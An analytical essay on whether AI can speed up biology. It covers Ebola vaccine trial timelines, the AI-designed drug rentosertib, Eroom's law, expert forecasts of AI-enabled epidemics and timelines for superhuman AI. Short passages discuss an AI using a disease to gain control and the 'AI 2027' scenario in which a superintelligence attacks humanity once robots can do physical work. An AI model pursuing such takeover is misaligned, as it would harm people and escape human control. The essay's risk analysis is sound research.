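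On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. Nicole Lurie and Kate Kelland work for CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Their article, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026), describes a very fast start. CEPI awarded funding for three vaccines within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of one of them, designed at the University of Oxford. Researchers began Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time they had needed in the West African epidemic of 2014.

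The later stages were slower. On 26 October, 164 days after the declaration, researchers vaccinated the first participant in the Tumaini efficacy trial, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). They started with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against a related virus. Researchers added the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By 29 November, the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

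The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, but people lack evidence that it works. To get that evidence faster, the researchers offer the vaccines to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). This raises the infection rate in the formula. The trial with 15,000 unvaccinated people would take 20 months if 0.05 percent of the general population caught Ebola each month, but two weeks if 2 percent of contacts did. Health workers have to find the contacts first, though, and Lurie and Kelland say that contact tracing in the outbreak is far from robust.

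Researchers had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007. Gavi says they focused on the more common Ebola virus instead because Bundibugyo was rare. A vaccine that had passed its first safety trials before May could have entered the efficacy trial months earlier. An AI could design candidate vaccines for every rare relative of a dangerous virus, but somebody would still have to pay to test vaccines that might never be needed.

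An outbreak can also end before a trial can show whether a vaccine works. In 2015, researchers in Liberia could not measure how well two Ebola vaccines protected people because there were too few new cases.

### Rentosertib

Vaccines move faster in an emergency than ordinary drugs do. Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found and designed with AI, has had a more typical path. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis.

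At the end of 2019, Insilico Medicine identified the protein that the drug blocks (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* says it took 18 months to find the drug and 30 months in all to finish the first safety tests. GEN's *Insilico’s AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* describes the start of Phase 2, in which researchers first look for signs that a drug works. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in Phase 3, the large trial that regulators rely on. Later dates are the company's plans.

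| Stage | Approximate dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 |
| Preparation and first safety tests | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 12 |
| Waiting for Phase 2 to start | Mid-2022 to April 2023 | 10 |
| Phase 2 and preparation for Phase 3 | April 2023 to September 2026 | 41 |
| Enrolling Phase 3 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Following the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
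| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

AI greatly shortened the stage in the first row, finding a drug candidate. This usually takes four or five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so Insilico saved about three by doing it in 18 months. Even if this stage had taken no time, the whole path would still take more than nine years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic", which is almost the same as MIRI's comparison with the fast car.

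The company skipped a larger Phase 2 trial in China and went straight to Phase 3, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Even so, if everything goes to plan, approval will come about nine years after the first human tests. The average is 10.5 years, according to the industry association BIO (2021).

Finding patients will take longer than treating them. The Phase 3 trial needs 320 people at about 50 hospitals, and each takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Enrolling them will take 26 months, with each hospital finding about one new patient every four months. An AI that searched medical records could probably find eligible patients faster, and more money would pay for more hospitals. If all 320 enrolled in the first month, the results would come about two years sooner. The treatment period would still last 52 weeks unless regulators accepted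 a shorter trial.

The evidence that rentosertib works is still limited. Insilico Medicine reported that in the Phase 2 trial, the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. That is encouraging for a disease in which this amount normally falls, but the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety. At the usual success rates for Phase 3 and regulatory review, the drug would have about an even chance of approval.

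### How often drugs found with AI succeed

Saving three years on discovery matters less if the drug then fails. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives the usual success rates, based on nearly 11,000 development programmes. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a study by Jayatunga and colleagues that gives counts for AI-discovered drugs. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives newer figures comparing small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

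| Stage | All drugs, 2014 to 2023 | AI-discovered drugs (Jayatunga and colleagues) | Small companies using AI, latest three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 87% (21 of 24) | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 40% (4 of 10) | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| Phase 3 | 55% | No figure | Too few to judge |
| Regulatory review | 92% | No figure | No figure |

Multiplying the rates in the first column gives a 6.7 percent chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will reach patients, or one in 15. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 75 percent and changed nothing else, the chance would be 10.6 percent, or about one in nine. That would be a valuable improvement, though most candidates would still fail.

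The Phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs looks better than the usual 28 percent, but ten drugs are too few to tell. If the true rate were 28 percent, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30 percent of the time. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason why AI helps in Phase 1 but not clearly in Phase 2. AI has much more data about molecules than about whole patients. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule's properties, such as whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, while Phase 2 tests the biological idea that blocking a particular protein will make patients better.

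Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly an illusion. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Citeline says the industry's Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit early and stop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. A young AI company that needs to show investors progress may continue where a large drug company would stop. If that explained the whole advantage, AI companies' drugs should fail more often in Phase 2, but Roland reports that they don't, so some of the advantage is probably real.

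Some AI projects have failed at the biological step. According to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion Pharmaceuticals found limited benefit from one of its drugs, and Exscientia dropped a programme after a competitor's trial results suggested that the approach didn't work very well.

### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this decline Eroom's law, which is Moore spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips over decades. The decline came even as scientists learned to read DNA, measure the shapes of proteins and use robots to test huge numbers of chemicals.

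Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical progress and the rules for clinical trials, uses this as evidence that intelligence is not the main limit (*Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, 2026). Teslo treats scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence. If a lack of intelligence were holding back drug development, those better tools should have made it cheaper.

That depends on why the trend happened, and there are several explanations. Companies may have found the easy drugs first. New drugs also have to compete with effective older ones. For example, a new pill for high blood pressure has to beat cheap pills that already work well, which takes a large trial. Regulators have asked for more evidence over time, and trials have become more expensive. Companies may also have chosen their drugs badly by relying on fast laboratory tests that poorly predict what will happen in patients.

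A more intelligent system would help with some of these causes more than others. It could find drugs that were too hard for people to find, and it might choose candidates much better. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that even a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can help more than running ten times as many tests. If poor prediction is the main cause, the industry ran more tests when it needed better judgment, and Eroom's law is only weak evidence against the value of intelligence. If the main cause is the cost of trials and rules, as Teslo thinks, a system that designs better drugs would help much less.

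The decline has eased in the past decade, and Teslo mentions two reasons. Genetics has helped companies choose better targets, which supports the view that poor choices contributed to the decline. Companies have also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence because patients have few other options. That supports the view that rules contributed too. Both causes are probably real, but the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

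AI has not yet made drug development faster overall. Roland reports that total development time grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, largely because of slow enrolment, and the gaps between trials also grew.

### Amodei and Teslo

Amodei makes the best-known case that AI could speed up biology enormously. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, a description he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He predicts that such a system could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100.

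He doesn't expect intelligence to solve everything, and names five things that limit what it can do:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells take time to grow
- a lack of good data
- the complexity of living things
- human constraints, such as laws and bureaucracy
- the laws of physics

Amodei considers only the laws of physics absolute, and he expects an AI to find ways around most of the other limits over time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals.

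Amodei thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and his main argument is that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His favourite example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Such discoveries often come from the same few people working with little money, which suggests to Amodei that talent is scarcer than equipment. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AIs could pursue many of them at once.

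The CRISPR example supports him only in part. Scientists showed in 2012 how to use CRISPR to edit genes, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If a smarter scientist had had the idea in 1995, which is possible, patients would have benefited many years sooner, but they would still have waited about a decade after the idea.

For the benefits of a century to fit into ten years, as Amodei predicts, discoveries must also reach patients sooner. Suppose biologists make one major discovery a year, and each takes ten years to reach patients. If AI raises the rate to ten a year in 2030, patients will still get one new kind of treatment a year until 2040, when they will start to get ten. Amodei expects the delay to fall to about a year. He argues that trials are slow mostly because typical drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit.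 Trials of a drug that worked extremely well would need fewer.

This is true of many cancer drugs and vaccines, but less so of treatments for slow diseases. It might take years to show that even an excellent Alzheimer's treatment prevents memory loss. Testing ten times as many drugs would also require far more trial patients, and Insilico expects to take more than two years to find 320.

Teslo expects medicine to depend on trials and regulation more than ever as AI improves. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Her examples are treatments that already work, where the obstacle is cost rather than a lack of better ideas. Adaptimmune brought two therapies for rare cancers to market and is still struggling to survive because they cost so much to develop. Doctors saved a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing treatment made only for him, but they can't easily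 do the same for other children because manufacturing is so expensive, partly due to regulation.

Even an extremely persuasive AI could not shorten the parts of a trial that consist of waiting for a patient's lungs to change. The essay opens with a dinner at which somebody from an AI company answered Teslo's worries about regulation by saying that AI would soon be that persuasive. Such an AI might talk politicians into changing the rules, but officials can understand an argument and still refuse it because they expect to be blamed if a drug kills people.

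Amodei and Teslo both think that AI will speed up the work before clinical trials, that bureaucracy makes trials slower than they need to be, and that data from real patients is essential. Amodei also says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". They disagree mainly about whether greater intelligence will remove the other limits or only mean that research runs into them sooner. A reader quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks even Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that a superintelligence wouldn't find a way around a given bottleneck.

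So far, the evidence fits Teslo's view better. AI has shortened discovery by years, while trials have become longer. But Amodei was describing systems much more capable than those that designed rentosertib, and the COVID vaccines show that institutions can cut years from the process when they want to. A good test would be whether the next drug with a very large benefit completes its trials in one or two years without a pandemic.

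### Why protection takes longer than harm

These delays mostly affect people who want to protect others. A company can't give a vaccine to healthy people without showing that it is safe. A vaccine that seriously harmed one in 10,000 people would injure 100,000 if a billion received it. People are left unprotected if defenders fail at any of the steps Lurie and Kelland describe: detecting the outbreak, then developing, testing, approving, producing and delivering a vaccine.

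Someone who wanted to spread a disease wouldn't need approval or proof of safety. They also wouldn't have to reach the whole population, because an infectious disease spreads by itself. If AI sped up design equally for both sides, the attacker could gain more, because design accounts for so little of the defender's delay. Software makers are in a better position, because they can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

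An attacker still needs materials and skilled people and must work in secret, while defenders can openly use thousands of laboratories and hospitals. A disease is also a poor way to gain control, because whoever released it couldn't undo the release and it might kill their own supporters. An AI wouldn't fall ill, but it would still need people to run power stations and repair its computers, unless machines could already do that work.

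Defenders can also act before they have a vaccine. If infections double every ten days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 100 days. If people lengthen the doubling time to 30 days by isolating the sick, wearing masks and improving ventilation, infections grow only about tenfold in that time. These measures can start as soon as somebody notices the outbreak, without a new design or an efficacy trial, though they work only if enough people cooperate.

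## Surveys of scientists and expert forecasts

If AI speeds up design but not testing, scientists should end up with more ideas than they can test, and many say they have. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. For 44 percent, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research within two years.

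Nearly half of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saved seven hours, that would be more than an hour and three-quarters. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking may mean running the experiment.

A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month but gets fifteen will have a backlog of 60 after a year. It will make discoveries faster only if it gets better at choosing which ten to test. Codreanu hopes AI will help with that choice, though the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested rarely picked the right next experiment. The survey didn't measure how good the untested ideas were.

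Scientists know what work is waiting in their own laboratories, so their answers are decent evidence of where research is delayed, but worse evidence of how many hours AI saves. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. The backlog of laboratory work could also have other causes, such as budget cuts.

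Google has an interest in the results. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors have a Google affiliation, and the company offers AI science tools to businesses such as Bayer Crop Science, according to the newsletter The Deep View. This is more reason to doubt the seven hours than the backlog, which is less flattering to the product. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a similar study from OpenAI, found that 98 percent of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all three authors have ties to OpenAI, and the scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so few were likely to be sceptics.

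### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Around the start of 2025, both groups estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

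| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would stop users from getting around their models' refusals, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. One version also required companies to keep their best models' files private, which looks hard to do now that anyone can download models only months behind the leaders.

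*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a simple model of attacks by lone individuals. In the model, the yearly risk rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI helps many more science graduates make such viruses and plan attacks. The model also relies partly on expert judgment, so it isn't an independent check.

Two of the questions now have answers, and the forecasters were wrong in opposite directions. Most expected AI to match the top virologists on the written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The second answer came from the Massachusetts trial of novices in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 17 virologists, to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

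| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. The two errors suggest that the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would learn to answer questions and overestimated how much the answers would help someone doing laboratory work.

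The trial's results lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the success rate with models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

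The estimates are also puzzlingly inconsistent. The first group's median expert said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, yet the second group, surveyed months later about a slightly broader event, still put the risk at 0.3 percent. The two groups contained different people, and some may have considered the test less meaningful once a model had passed it. Whatever the reason, the 1.5 percent estimate was a poor guide to what forecasters would believe after AI matched the virologists.

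### Dates for AI that outperforms experts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when much more capable AI systems will arrive, using two main milestones. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work.

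The group's forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further change. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

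Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself probably causes about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

They calculated the date in several ways and got answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the calculations use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about its own work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

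Neither milestone requires a new factory or laboratory. An AI can improve AI software on existing computers, so the main physical limit in these forecasts is the supply of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this kind of progress from kinds that also need better chips or more chip factories, which take longer. A forecast that AI will beat experts by 2028 therefore doesn't imply that new vaccines or weapons will exist by then.

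The *AI 2027* scenario did go further. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its authors describes people starting to colonize space around 2030, though he suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of possibilities. Even this scenario leaves time for construction. In its worst ending, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, but the AI doesn't attack humanity until 2030, when robots can do the physical work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody estimates how long an AI of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology.

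### Naam and Narayanan

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects very rapid progress but no runaway explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, if an improvement worth ten points leads to a series of further improvements, each a fifth as large as the one before, the total gain is only 12.5 points. The total would grow without limit only if each improvement were at least as large as the last.

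Naam wrote this in September, before METR published its estimate, and argued in part that progress showed no runaway acceleration. Progress at Anthropic now seems to be accelerating, though a speed-up of 1.7 times could still level off. Naam also thinks AI is already superintelligent in some narrow areas. If Sotala is right about "crucial capabilities", that might be enough to make AI dangerous.

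In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used evidence from inside the companies to compare the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with the length that standard test results would predict. The predictions were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 at both. If task lengths doubled every 4.2 months, as METR found for programming tests, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only about 21 months. But Naam reports that from June to October, real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast, so the delay is getting longer.

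Narayanan argues that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. In his view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people still have to do the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next, and that work limits the speed of the whole process. Teslo says much the same about clinical trials.

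How much this slows things down depends, as in Amdahl's law, on the share of time spent on work between tasks. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, which discusses an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the essay was about models like those of July 2025, whereas AI companies' leaders were talking about very different future systems. Narayanan allows for such a change in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says AI will behave like a normal technology unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He wants people to keep enough of a role to stay in control, so companies could choose to remove part of the limit he describes.

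### What would settle the dispute

Both sides make predictions that people could check within about a year.

| What to measure | If Lifland and colleagues are right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI progress, about 1.7 times at Anthropic in late 2026 | It keeps rising through 2027 | It levels off |
| Length of real tasks that AI completes inside AI companies | It grows at least as fast as on tests | It falls further behind |
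| What happens when AI does nearly every research task | Companies no longer need human researchers | Companies still need them, and progress doesn't suddenly jump |

Some of the disagreement is about how to read the same data. Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and project a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Narayanan notes that the figure for the highest level is still zero and doubts that reaching that level would change much.

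How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the measure used. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research had reached only 17 percent of what it had predicted. By November, the group thought the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario. Since the estimate went from far behind to ahead in a few months, the speedup is either changing very fast or hard to measure, and probably both.

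None of these measures would show whether AI was speeding up biology. One could instead track how long clinical trials take or, if Google repeats its survey, whether scientists' backlogs have shrunk.

### How far to trust the forecasts

No one has observed a superintelligence or an epidemic that AI helped someone cause, so nobody can check how well these forecasters predict such events. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the annual risk is 0.3 percent rather than 1.5 percent, because the chance of seeing none is 97 percent at the lower risk and 86 percent at the higher.

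The forecasters also disagree widely. Before the Massachusetts results, a quarter of the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times higher. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers. Some of that change may be learning, but people also tend to move towards the group's view even when it is wrong.

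The forecasts are more useful for comparing possibilities than for their exact numbers. A government can act on the experts' view that safeguards would remove most of the added danger without knowing whether the risk is 0.3 or 1 percent. The predicted dates deserve less trust than the predicted direction of change, a distinction Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Kokotajlo's group, for example, moved its forecast dates by a year or more in three months because of one report about one company. It would be reasonable to prepare for AI that outperforms experts in 2027, but not to plan only for that date.

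None of these surveys asked whether an AI or its owner could keep a lead over everyone else. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast has the earliest dates, think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. This gives a reason to doubt that a company could keep its lead.
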